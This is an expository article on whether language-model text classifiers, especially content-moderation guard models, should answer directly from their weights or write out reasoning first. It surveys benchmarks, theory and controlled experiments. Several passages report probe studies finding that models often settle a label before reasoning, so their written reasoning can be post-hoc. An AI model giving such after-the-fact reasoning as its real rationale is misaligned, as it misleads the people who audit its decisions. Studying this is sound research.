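# Should a language model's classification knowledge live in its weights or in its written reasoning?

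## Two ways a language model can classify, and what is in dispute

Text classification means assigning a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, harmful or harmless, or allowed or forbidden under a site's rules. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can either give the label immediately or write out some reasoning first. Researchers disagree about which is better. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) found in *TextReasoningBench* that many ways of eliciting reasoning multiply the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) by 10 to 100. A platform that screens every message would use those extra tokens each time.

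### One message, two routes

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants its own policy on posts about cheating. Suppose the policy reads: "Remove posts that explain how to cheat in ranked matches. Posts that report a cheat may stay, unless they give enough detail to copy it." A player writes: "Two people on the harbor map keep shooting through the wall. They crouch behind the crates and unplug the controller for a second. Please fix this." The right label is "remove" because the post, though a sincere complaint, gives enough detail for anyone who reads it to copy the cheat.

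Call the policy and the message together the input $x$, and the label $y$. On the direct route, the computer runs $x$ once through the model's weights, the numbers that training fixed. This single run is a forward pass. It ends in a score for each label, which a standard formula turns into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{direct}}(y \mid x)$$

Say that "remove" gets 0.45. The post sounds like a complaint, most complaints are harmless, and so it stays up.

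On the other route the model first generates a reasoning text $r$, one token per forward pass, and each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. One possible text notes that the post reports a cheat, then that it names the spot and the controller trick, then that the "unless" clause applies. After that text, "remove" is very likely. Another possible text stops at "this is a report", and "keep" follows. The overall probability of a label is an average over all the texts the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is:

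$$p_{\text{reasoned}}(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

If 70 percent of the texts reach the "unless" clause and then give "remove" a probability of 0.98, while the other 30 percent miss it and give "remove" 0.10, the sum is about 0.72. The post comes down. (These numbers are only for illustration. They could as easily run the other way, with reasoning that talks the model out of a correct first answer.)

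Nobody computes this sum in practice because there are too many possible texts. A deployed model usually writes one $r$ and chooses a label based on it. With self-consistency, the model writes several and takes a majority vote over the labels. Guo and colleagues describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate of the sum.

The weights produce every probability in both formulas, including $p(r \mid x)$, so the written reasoning also comes from the weights. People disagree about where the decision is computed (before the text, or partly through it) and whether the model should be trained on examples with labels alone or with reasoning as well. Na (2026) points out in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that the model generates $r$ from $x$, so $r$ contains no information about the correct label that $x$ lacked. Writing $r$ can still make the label easier to compute, because every later pass can use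 an intermediate conclusion once it is written.

Written reasoning can influence a decision only if it comes before the decision, and even then it may not. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), which is about models that choose actions from what they see, contrasts reasoning generated before a decision with reasoning generated after it.

### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose 1,000 posts arrive, 10 of them break the policy, and a classifier flags 28 posts, 8 of them correctly. Accuracy is the share of all posts that get the correct label, here 97.8 percent. Google points out in its teaching material that a model that never flags anything scores 99 percent when only 1 percent of cases are positive, so 97.8 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Recall is the share of violating posts that the classifier catches, here 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of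 harmless posts that it flags by mistake, here 20 out of 990, or about 2 percent. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the policy, here 8 out of 28, or about 29 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.42.

All of these depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a post, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen violating post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* treats it as a measure of how well a model separates the two classes. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation, but a value of 0.95 does not mean that 95 percent of the labels are right.

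### Chain-of-thought prompting and where it helps

Nye and colleagues had earlier had models write intermediate computations, mainly for programs, on "scratchpads", according to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The version of written reasoning that caught on came from Google in January 2022. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), put eight worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and did not change the model's weights. With this prompt, PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. The gains appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and on the easiest one-step problems they were tiny or negative.

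Two of their control tests bear on this dispute. In one, the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, and did about as well as with no reasoning at all. If reasoning had helped only because the worked examples reminded the model of things it knew, this version should have helped too. In the other, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, which gave it extra computation without content, and this did not help either.

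Researchers went on to use chain-of-thought prompting on nearly every kind of task, and in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked whether it helped on those tasks. They reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of objects), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. Across all other categories, the average was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues do not count that 0.7-point difference as an improvement, because reasoning uses more computation and a fair test would give direct answering the same amount.

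Their own experiments, on 20 datasets and 14 models, gave similar results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95 percent of the total gain from written reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. When they split problems into making a plan and carrying it out, written reasoning helped mostly with carrying it out, and giving the plan to a conventional program usually worked better still.

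For content moderation this favors the direct route, but I would not push it very far.

The comparisons cover models prompted to reason, but not the later models trained to reason at length. Some written policies also look more like logic problems than sentiment classification. MuSR, a dataset with moderate gains, contains murder mysteries in which the murderer is whoever had motive, means and opportunity. Similarly, the forum's policy applies when a post describes a cheat, the cheat is for ranked play, and the description is detailed enough to copy.

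### What "knowledge" can mean here

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "knowledge". It can mean a stored fact, such as that the harbor map belongs to ranked play; a decision boundary between "remove" and "keep", learned from many labeled posts and stored in the weights; or a rule in the prompt that the model has to apply on the spot.

A model may store a fact in its weights but fail to recall it in a single pass. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete it in something like its original context, and as known if the model could answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. The frontier models had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning. Across models, reasoning recovered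 40 to 65 percent of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that even filler text helps. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think.", repeated to the original length, and its accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2 percent, up from 20.6 percent with reasoning off. The dots tested in 2022, by contrast, did not help. Models trained to reason may have learned to use the extra passes, but the tasks also differ, so the comparison is loose.

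OpenAI explains that a traditional safety classifier never receives the policy. Instead, training on thousands of labeled posts produces a decision boundary based on whatever features separate the two groups. The resulting weights need not contain anything that corresponds to the word "unless" in the policy, and if the forum changes its policy, someone has to collect new labels and train the classifier again.

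If the rule is in the prompt, the forum can change it by editing a sentence. How well the model then follows that sentence depends partly on what it has already learned. According to *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), models rely on their weights for kinds of input they have seen often and on the context where examples were scarce, and further training can shift them from context to weights. Neither location reliably produces more rule-based behavior. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports that models tended strongly to generalize by rule, from a few decisive features, when the information was in the weights. But in large models pretrained on language, rule-based behavior was stronger when the information was in the context.

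### Three claims for the weights

The view that classification knowledge belongs in the weights combines three claims and has no single founder. Different people hold these claims for different reasons, and any of them could be true even if the others were false.

The descriptive claim is that the label is already settled when the reasoning begins. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, argue this about decisions to refuse or comply with a request. Their probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, predicted the eventual decision from the first token of the reasoning with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, argue the same about decisions to call a software tool.

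*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies two-way classification. It calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model has determined it before reasoning, and calls reasoning that follows such an answer "post-hoc". The evidence for pre-commitment varies by task. Probes predicted the model's coming answer almost perfectly when it judged whether social behavior was acceptable (AUROC above 0.99), but less well on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. All these probes predict the model's answer, whether or not it is correct.

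The performance claim is that reasoning adds no accuracy. Na makes this claim about guard models, the classifiers that screen prompts and responses for harm, after training the same base model with and without reasoning text. Guo and colleagues make a weaker claim. In their tests of ordinary text classification, simple forms of reasoning typically raised large models' scores by 1 to 3 points, while more elaborate forms often failed to raise scores or lowered them.

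The design claim is that builders should train the knowledge into the weights. Na recommends a small classifier trained on labels alone as the default guard. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, want to train long business policies into a model so that the prompt doesn't have to include them, and they shortened prompts by up to 97.3 percent. But their training data include written reasoning, and their model still reasons in writing before it acts, so their method doesn't fit a simple choice between weights and reasoning.

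These claims are distinct, though easily confused. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on changed the majority decision for up to 30 percent of prompts, but no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Reasoning therefore changed decisions without making them better overall. Conversely, a model may settle 95 percent of its labels before it reasons, and reasoning may still correct mistakes among the rest. Even if reasoning added nothing during labeling, training on reasoning text might still have produced better weights.

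### Three claims for written reasoning

One part of the opposing view is that reasoning computes something a single pass does not. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 that intermediate steps let a model spend more computation on harder problems. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes the argument more formal by treating answering as classification among many options. Splitting one large choice into a sequence of smaller ones can cut the error substantially, up to a certain depth. The forum has only two labels, so this argument applies less directly there, but "is this a report?" and "could a reader copy it?" may each be easier to answer than "does this break the policy?"

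Reasoning also lets a model apply rules it was never trained on. This is OpenAI's main argument for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take any written policy along with the content to judge. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, so the argument applies mainly to policies that lack such labels. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, with no detectable difference on familiar policies and a 17.3-point advantage for reasoning on unseen ones.

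The last part is that people can check written reasoning. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model, but granted that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question. OpenAI offers the reasoning to developers for review, and even Na accepts that a rationale that leaves the verdict unchanged is useful for an audit. A reader can check whether the reasoning is sound and whether it led to the label. A moderator can compare "the post gives enough detail to copy the trick" with the post itself and catch a bad argument, whatever produced the label. To treat the same sentence as the reason the model chose "remove", the moderator would also need to know that the descriptive claim is false in that case.

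## What theory and small synthetic tests say one forward pass can do

### Reasoning adds no information about the label

Na's point that the reasoning text contains nothing about the correct label that the input lacked has an exact form. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the correct label and $R$ the reasoning text. Sampling adds some randomness to $R$, but that randomness has nothing to do with $Y$, so

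$$I(Y;R\mid X) = H(Y\mid X) - H(Y\mid X,R) = 0$$

Here $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label given the input, and the conditional mutual information $I(Y;R\mid X)$ is how much the reasoning reduces that uncertainty. Na derives the result from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A moderator with unlimited time who has the forum's policy and the post about the harbor map would learn nothing about the right label from the model's notes.

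The same argument would apply to a network's layers. Their activations are also computed from $X$, so they carry no new information about $Y$ either, yet a classifier would do worse without them. $H(Y\mid X)$ describes the uncertainty left for an ideal reader who extracts everything the input implies, which a forward pass does not always do. Similarly, the numbers 4,817 and 3,906 determine their product, but most people need paper to work it out. Na concedes this, calling the argument "almost definitional", and bases the case against reasoning in guard models on measurements, such as the finding that a straight line nearly separates harmful from harmless content in a trained model's activations.

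The equation also fails if anything besides $X$ goes into $R$. If the model searches the forum's archive halfway through its reasoning, the result can add new information about the label. Na lists such lookups among the cases where reasoning should help, along with multi-step policies and rules that build on one another. The equation also covers only labeling, not training. In training, the reasoning texts for Na's guard models had annotations supporting the correct verdict.

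### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so the number of sequential steps in a single pass does not grow with the length of the input. Each token the model writes adds another pass, which starts again at the first layer.

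*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) summarizes what theorists have proved about the limits of a single forward pass. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that transformers cannot solve certain problems without written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that any problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. They also proved that a large enough budget of written tokens extends the range of problems a transformer can solve.

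The proofs assume that the number of layers stays fixed while inputs grow without limit, and that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. Showing that a particular problem needs written steps usually also requires assuming that $\mathsf{TC}^0$ is strictly smaller than the next class up, $\mathsf{NC}^1$.

A classification task qualifies if the number of steps that depend on one another grows with the length of the input. One example is evaluating a deeply nested expression of ANDs, ORs and NOTs. A similar task on the forum would be a long thread in which players keep swapping accounts with each other, under a policy that forbids posts by whoever ends up holding a banned account. The rule about cheats does not qualify, because it combines a small, fixed number of yes-or-no conditions, which a shallow circuit can easily do. Judging one of those conditions, such as whether there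 is enough detail to copy, may be hard, but the theorems don't show that it needs more steps in sequence.

A layer can also advance more than one step. Suppose a model has to follow a chain of links from A to B to C and so on. If every layer joins the paths found by the layer below, the length of the known paths doubles with each layer, so a chain of $k$ links needs only about $\log_2 k$ layers. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, point out that six layers would in principle be enough for fifteen links this way. Frontier models have more than a hundred layers, and Balesni and colleagues say it is unclear how much the bounds matter for them in practice. For moderation, where inputs are a few pages at most, the bounds probably matter very little.

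They also concern only whether suitable weights exist. Whether training finds those weights, from a realistic amount of data, is a separate problem.

### Splitting one large choice into smaller ones

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* analyzes a classifier trained on $D$ examples, spread evenly over $m$ classes. The inputs vary along $d$ independent directions (their intrinsic dimension). If the classifier labels its training examples correctly, its error on a new input is at most the distance to the nearest training example of the same class, times the rate at which its output can change between the two.

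Both factors grow with the number of classes. Each class has only $D/m$ examples, so the typical distance to the nearest one grows as $(m/D)^{1/d}$. And $m$ regions packed into the same space lie only about $m^{-1/d}$ apart, so the output has to switch from one class to another over a shorter stretch, and its rate of change grows as $m^{1/d}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$E \approx c\, m^{2/d} D^{-1/d}$$

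with $c$ a constant. Now take a task with $N$ possible answers. The model can choose among all $N$ at once, or it can make $n$ smaller choices with $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_n$ options, whose product is $N$. A mistake in any of the small choices spoils the answer, so the total error is at most the sum of the separate errors:

$$E_{\text{direct}} = c\,D^{-1/d}\, N^{2/d} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{reasoned}} \le c\,D^{-1/d} \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}$$

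Since $N^{2/d}$ is the product of the terms $m_k^{2/d}$, reasoning reduces the error when the product of those terms is larger than their sum. The sum is smallest when every step has the same number of options $m$. There are then $\ln N/\ln m$ steps, and the quantity to minimize is $m^{2/d}/\ln m$. Its derivative is zero where $\ln m = d/2$, which gives the best number of options per step and the best number of steps:

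$$m^* = e^{d/2} \qquad\qquad n^* = \frac{2}{d}\ln N$$

For example, if $d = 4$, $N = 4{,}096$ and $c\,D^{-1/d} = 0.005$, then the exponent $2/d$ is one half. Each step therefore contributes the square root of its number of options, and $m^*$ is about 7.4.

| Steps | Options per step | Sum of square roots | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 4,096 | 64 | 32% |
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 8% |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 6% |
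| 4 | 8 | 11.3 | 5.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 6% |
| 12 | 2 | 17.0 | 8.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the first split. Longer reasoning that breaks up the steps keeps lowering the error until each step has about $m^*$ options. When steps have fewer options than that, splitting them further only adds chances to go wrong, as in the last two rows.

A choice between two labels can't be split into smaller choices. With four labels and the same $d$, a direct choice gives 2 units of error and two binary steps give 2.8. The formulas imply that two equal steps break even with a direct choice when $N = 2^d$, which is 16 labels for $d = 4$ and about 1,000 for $d = 10$. Taken literally, the theory implies that any classifier that only has to say "remove" or "keep" should not use reasoning.

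There are three reasons not to take this literally. First, the derivation assumes that each class is one connected region of the input space, and the result depends on that assumption. In the theory's own test on images, error grew with the number of classes when each class grouped similar pictures, but stayed roughly flat when each class was a random collection. "Remove" may be closer to a random collection, since a post that explains a cheat and a post that sells stolen accounts have little in common except the label. We also don't know how many distinct cases the two labels cover. Second, the theory assumes that the model can already tell which next steps are plausible, so it leaves out the errors of a model that never considers the "unless" clause. Third, the formula for $E_{\text{direct}}$ treats an upper bound on the error as the error itself, so the real advantage of reasoning may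 be smaller than it appears in the table.

The experiments broadly fit the theory. Two-layer transformers trained on artificial logic trees made the fewest errors when every level of the tree had the same number of branches. Extra depth hurt them when there were few branches per level and helped when there were many. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompts that asked for progressively more checking first lowered the error on math problems, then raised it. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern on competition problems, except in the hardest group, where no best length was clear. The paper does not claim that this proves an optimum exists in real models. It predicts that the best reasoning length will shrink as models improve, because their internal states will capture more of the relevant dimensions, and $n^*$ falls as $d$ rises.

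### Small transformers trained on logic

Maltoni and Ferrara trained small transformers from scratch on a task with two labels. The input is a list of five implications, such as K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E, followed by a query, such as A→E. The label is 1 if the query follows from the list (here it does, through B, C and D) and 0 if the chain breaks. There are about 469 billion possible inputs, far too many to memorize.

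A tiny model with two layers and 144,384 parameters learned this task from 3,072 examples when the targets included the chain written out in order. It reached about 100 percent accuracy on new inputs, but only a fifth of the training runs did so within 250 passes through the data, compared with four fifths for a larger model. Maltoni and Ferrara traced the procedure inside the trained model. Some attention links look up the implication that starts with the current letter, and others carry its conclusion forward to start the next lookup.

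A six-layer model trained on 150,000 examples with labels alone got nearly everything right in training but performed at about chance on new inputs. Six layers are enough to follow five links, even at one link per layer, so the model failed because the labels gave it too little to learn from, not because a single pass could not compute the answer. The result also counts against a literal reading of the tree theory, because written steps turned failure into success with only two labels.

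An accident in the same project is at least as relevant to moderation. In an early version of the data, the negative examples happened to contain one more distinct letter than the positive ones. A two-layer model trained on labels alone then succeeded, and its test score suggested that it had learned logic, but Maltoni and Ferrara found that it was counting letters. A guard model trained on labels could likewise rely on any feature that happens to correlate with harmful posts in its training data, and a test set collected in the same way would not reveal this.

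Their other task was to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to a given leaf. A model has to work out the whole path before writing the first step, because the correct branch at the root depends on where the leaf is. A six-layer model trained on written paths learned to do this in a single pass with 99.9 percent accuracy. The same kind of model, trained only to answer whether the leaf could be reached, stayed at 50 to 60 percent once Maltoni and Ferrara had removed a bias from the data. Their explanation is that written paths work as a curriculum, where the model first learns the last steps, which are close to the leaf and easy to predict, and then builds up to the hard ones.

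Text can help during training even when the model ends up doing the task without it. Whether text also helps when the model answers depends on the order of the steps. A two-layer model that had to write the path from root to leaf reached 54 percent. When it could write the path from leaf to root, where each node has only one parent and each step makes the next one easy, it reached 99.7 percent after two passes through the data.

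In a broader comparison using stored facts, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025, *The Kinetics of Reasoning*) trained two versions of each 12-layer transformer, one to write its intermediate steps and one to give only the answers. Both versions were trained on all the basic facts about 1,000 invented entities, but on questions that combine facts for only 90 percent of them. The test questions were about the other 10 percent.

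| Task on held-out entities | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Find the largest of three entities | 96% | 91% |
| Sort three entities (with partial credit) | 92% | 18% |
| Follow two relations in a row | 100% | 0% |
| Find the one entity that meets two conditions | 1% | 0% |

Every model scored 100 percent on questions about the entities it had practiced with, so a test on familiar cases would have shown no difference between the two versions. The last row shows that written steps are not always enough. The models that used them mostly listed the right candidates for each condition but then failed to pick out the entity that appeared in both lists. Applying a policy with several conditions somewhat resembles this task, but it is easier because a moderator checks one given post against the conditions instead of searching for a post that meets them.

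Pengmei and colleagues also tracked the models during training. On comparison and sorting, the models with written steps went through a period when they often gave correct answers after wrong steps. With longer training, the steps and answers began to agree. A model whose training ended early could therefore produce correct labels with reasoning that had little to do with them.

### Facts that a model can state but not combine

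Language models store vast amounts of knowledge and are much better trained than these toys. The standard test of whether they can combine facts is the two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The model has to find John Lennon, whom researchers call the bridge, and then look up his spouse. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, summarizes earlier findings that models often fail such questions even though they can answer each half, and that the higher layers often don't use the bridge even when it appears in the model's activations. Scores on real facts are hard to interpret because a model may have read the answer somewhere and be recalling one fact instead of combining two.

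To avoid this problem, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets of the form "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also contained the combined question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both with and without written steps. For the other 243, the training data contained only the separate facts.

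On those 243, the models recalled the separate facts and could generally combine them in writing. When asked to answer immediately, they performed at chance, and the probability they gave the right city was no higher than if the answers had been shuffled.

One possible cause is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. If Hay's birthplace is stored in a lower layer than Russ's marriage, the forward pass has already gone past the birthplace's layer when it identifies Hay as Russ's spouse. But random placement should get the order right about half the time, and accuracy did not improve when Balesni and colleagues forced the marriages into lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones. Extra training to make the model represent the bridge (here, Hay) internally did not help either.

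The models could, however, combine facts that had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. After learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name the creator of that person's favorite language without first writing "Scala," the bridge between the two facts. Its accuracy was about 20 percent, well above chance. Balesni and colleagues conclude that language models can combine facts in a single pass, but that their success depends heavily on how they learned the facts. They suspect that training on a fact teaches the model to produce the bridge as an output, while the next lookup needs it as an input. Writing the bridge down solves the problem because the model then reads it like any other word.

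*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports evidence for this guess and a partial fix. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as a person's new Japanese citizenship, and then asked for the head of state of the person's country of citizenship. The models could state the new citizenship nearly every time. On 213 questions that required the new fact as an intermediate step, Qwen2.5-7B got 30 percent right. Before the fine-tuning, it had answered 54 percent of the same kind of question correctly from its own knowledge.

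Shi then looked at the activations at the words "the country of citizenship of" the person. In the layers where the next lookup reads them, these activations were still about as far from the model's representation of Japan as before the training. When Shi replaced them with the original model's activations for the word "Japan" in a neutral sentence, and changed nothing else, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from between 21 and 28 percent to about 55 percent. So the model could still do the second lookup. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output the new fact but left the old one in place for internal lookups.

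The fix is to add a term to the training objective that pulls those activations toward the ones for "Japan". With this term, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71 percent of the questions correctly in a single pass, more than it did using its own knowledge. An earlier method, which trains on practice questions that chain the facts, reached 27 percent, no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

This suggests that some failures to combine facts come from the training method and that a better method can fix them, which is good news for anyone who wants to keep a classifier's knowledge in its weights. But Shi mostly edited one fact at a time, and the bridge was always something the model already knew, so the results do not cover combining two invented facts. Builders who fine-tune guard models on labels in the ordinary way also get none of the benefit.

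### Larger and newer models

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and scale affects the results. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, using what it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gives three people's birth years, says that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat random guessing among the three years. The best reached about 50 percent, and only when there was no other text around the question.

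Frontier models can do much more than this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tested them on combinations of real facts that are unlikely to appear together in any document, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
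|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Guessing the most common answer would score under 5 percent. With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Progress has not been smooth, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are somewhat uncertain because Google offers no way to switch off its reasoning. The post worked around this by starting the model's answer for it and counting any response with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen. Still, the gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro is large, and models released since January may well do better.

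The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include prompts that counted from 1 to 300 after the question. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 60 percent on two hops and from 18 to 34 percent on three. The counted numbers are irrelevant to the question, and the model processes them in parallel because they are part of the prompt. They therefore give it more computation but no more sequential steps, whereas written reasoning provides both.

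The same post tests the two kinds of difficulty separately. When asked for the sum of two unrelated facts, such as an element's atomic number and a composer's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent. When they were asked instead for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their accuracy fell to 7.3 and 36 percent. In a single pass, models can now easily look up several facts in parallel and combine them, but they still have difficulty using the result for another lookup.

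This suggests that, for classification, how a policy's conditions depend on each other matters more than how many there are. If the model can judge each condition directly from the post, as with "describes a cheat" and "gives enough detail to copy", the task resembles the sum. If one condition depends on the answer to another, as when the rule for a post depends on its subject's category and a separate list defines that category, the task resembles the longer question. Newer models can handle some tasks of this second kind too when everything they need is in the prompt. Given lookup tables for each hop and several repetitions of the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop ones. A model can apply a policy in one pass more easily when the policy is in the prompt than when it is stored across the weights.

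### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Written reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact, even when it doesn't have to combine that fact with others. The fact-recall experiments by Calderon and colleagues and by Gekhman and colleagues already suggested this, and Columbia University's *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have* studies whether training can strengthen the effect. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the open model GPT-OSS-20B recalled 45.2 percent of the answers with its reasoning left empty and 60.1 percent with reasoning on. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall by another 1.1 points but did not improve results on math problems. The researchers take this as a sign that models trained to reason about math and code have not learned to reason well about what they remember.

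They then trained the model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model wrote some reasoning and an answer, and the reward depended only on the answer and its format. Recall rose from 60.1 to 70 percent. It also rose on collections of questions that were not part of the training, for example from 30.7 to 34.9 percent on Natural Questions, so the model had not merely memorized new answers. Fine-tuning on the original model's own successful reasoning helped much less, reaching 63.8 percent on TriviaQA. (The share of answers that matched word for word rose far more, from 36.5 to 63.6 percent, but much of that probably reflects better formatting.)

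It is less clear that better reasoning explains the gain. The trained model wrote more on average, but in many cases it gave the answer sooner. Asked which writer's early works make up *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained one wrote "Answer: Rudyard Kipling" and stopped. In this case the knowledge was already in the original model's weights, and its reasoning led to the wrong answer. Running the trained model with its reasoning off would show how much of the improvement came from better direct recall.

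A model can have knowledge in its weights but need text to recall it or combine it with other knowledge. For example, it may have learned separately that the harbor map belongs to ranked play and that explanations of cheats in ranked play must be removed. If a post explains a cheat for the harbor map without mentioning ranked play, the model may still answer "keep" unless it first writes down which mode the map belongs to.

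## Training the same model with and without reasoning text

It is hard to tell from published models whether written reasoning makes a classifier more accurate, because a guard model that reasons usually also differs from one that doesn't in size, architecture, training data and training method. Any of these could explain a higher score. The cleanest test is to train two copies of the same base model on the same inputs and labels for the same length of time, with one copy trained to write reasoning before each label and the other to write only the label. If the copy that reasons scores no higher, the reasoning text added no accuracy on that task for a model of that size.

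The copies still differ in two ways, because the first was trained on reasoning text and also writes it at test time. Training on the text might improve the weights while writing it makes the answers less accurate, or the reverse, and comparing the two copies' scores shows only the net effect. Some of the experiments below include an extra condition that partly separates these effects.

### Guard models trained on labels alone

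Na ran this test on the training data of GuardReasoner, an earlier guard model that reasons before its verdict. Each of the 127,465 examples has a reasoning text and three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses or complies, and whether the response is harmful. Na trained every model for one pass through the data and repeated each run with three random seeds. The score is the average F1 for the three labels on 13 public test sets.

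| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The difference on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.07 points, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 across only three seeds. These results can rule out a large benefit from reasoning, but not a benefit of half a point. On T5-base, reasoning text lowered the score by 7 points. Na attributes this to exposure bias. In training, the model always continues correct text, but at test time it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Because this problem may be specific to T5's design, Na treats the result only as supporting evidence.

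ModernBERT is an encoder, a type of model that reads the whole input in both directions and outputs a score for each label. It can't write text, so it has no version with reasoning. Na released the trained model as LeanGuard. It scored higher than the published GuardReasoner models with 1 billion parameters (82.05) and 3 billion (82.50), using about a hundredth of the computation. Na doesn't attribute the higher score to the lack of reasoning, since ModernBERT is also a newer model, and claims only that a small single-pass classifier is good enough. The controlled evidence covers models only up to 1.24 billion parameters. The paper's conclusion extends the finding from training the same base model with and without reasoning to 3 billion, but Na compares the 3-billion model with LeanGuard rather than with a label-only model of the same size.

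LeanGuard also needed relatively little data, reaching 81.43 with a quarter of the examples (about 32,000). Reasoning guards may need even less. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guards trained on 5,000 examples with reasoning matched the F1 of one trained on the full dataset. But that experiment varied only the amount of reasoning data, so it doesn't show whether 5,000 labels without reasoning would also have been enough.

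Na also tested what happens when some of the training labels are wrong, by corrupting a share of them at random.

| Share of labels corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard (one seed) | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5-base, labels only | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every tenth of the labels corrupted, and T5-base lost almost twice as much. Na presents this as evidence against the belief that heavy reasoning guards are more robust, but neither of these models reasons, and no reasoning guard went through the same corruption. The case against reasoning here is an argument. If a guard settles its verdict before it reasons, as Na's probe and resampling test suggest, its reasoning will not correct what bad labels have taught it. This is plausible but untested. (Na does compare the two kinds of guard directly at a strict limit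 on false alarms, where LeanGuard caught far more.)

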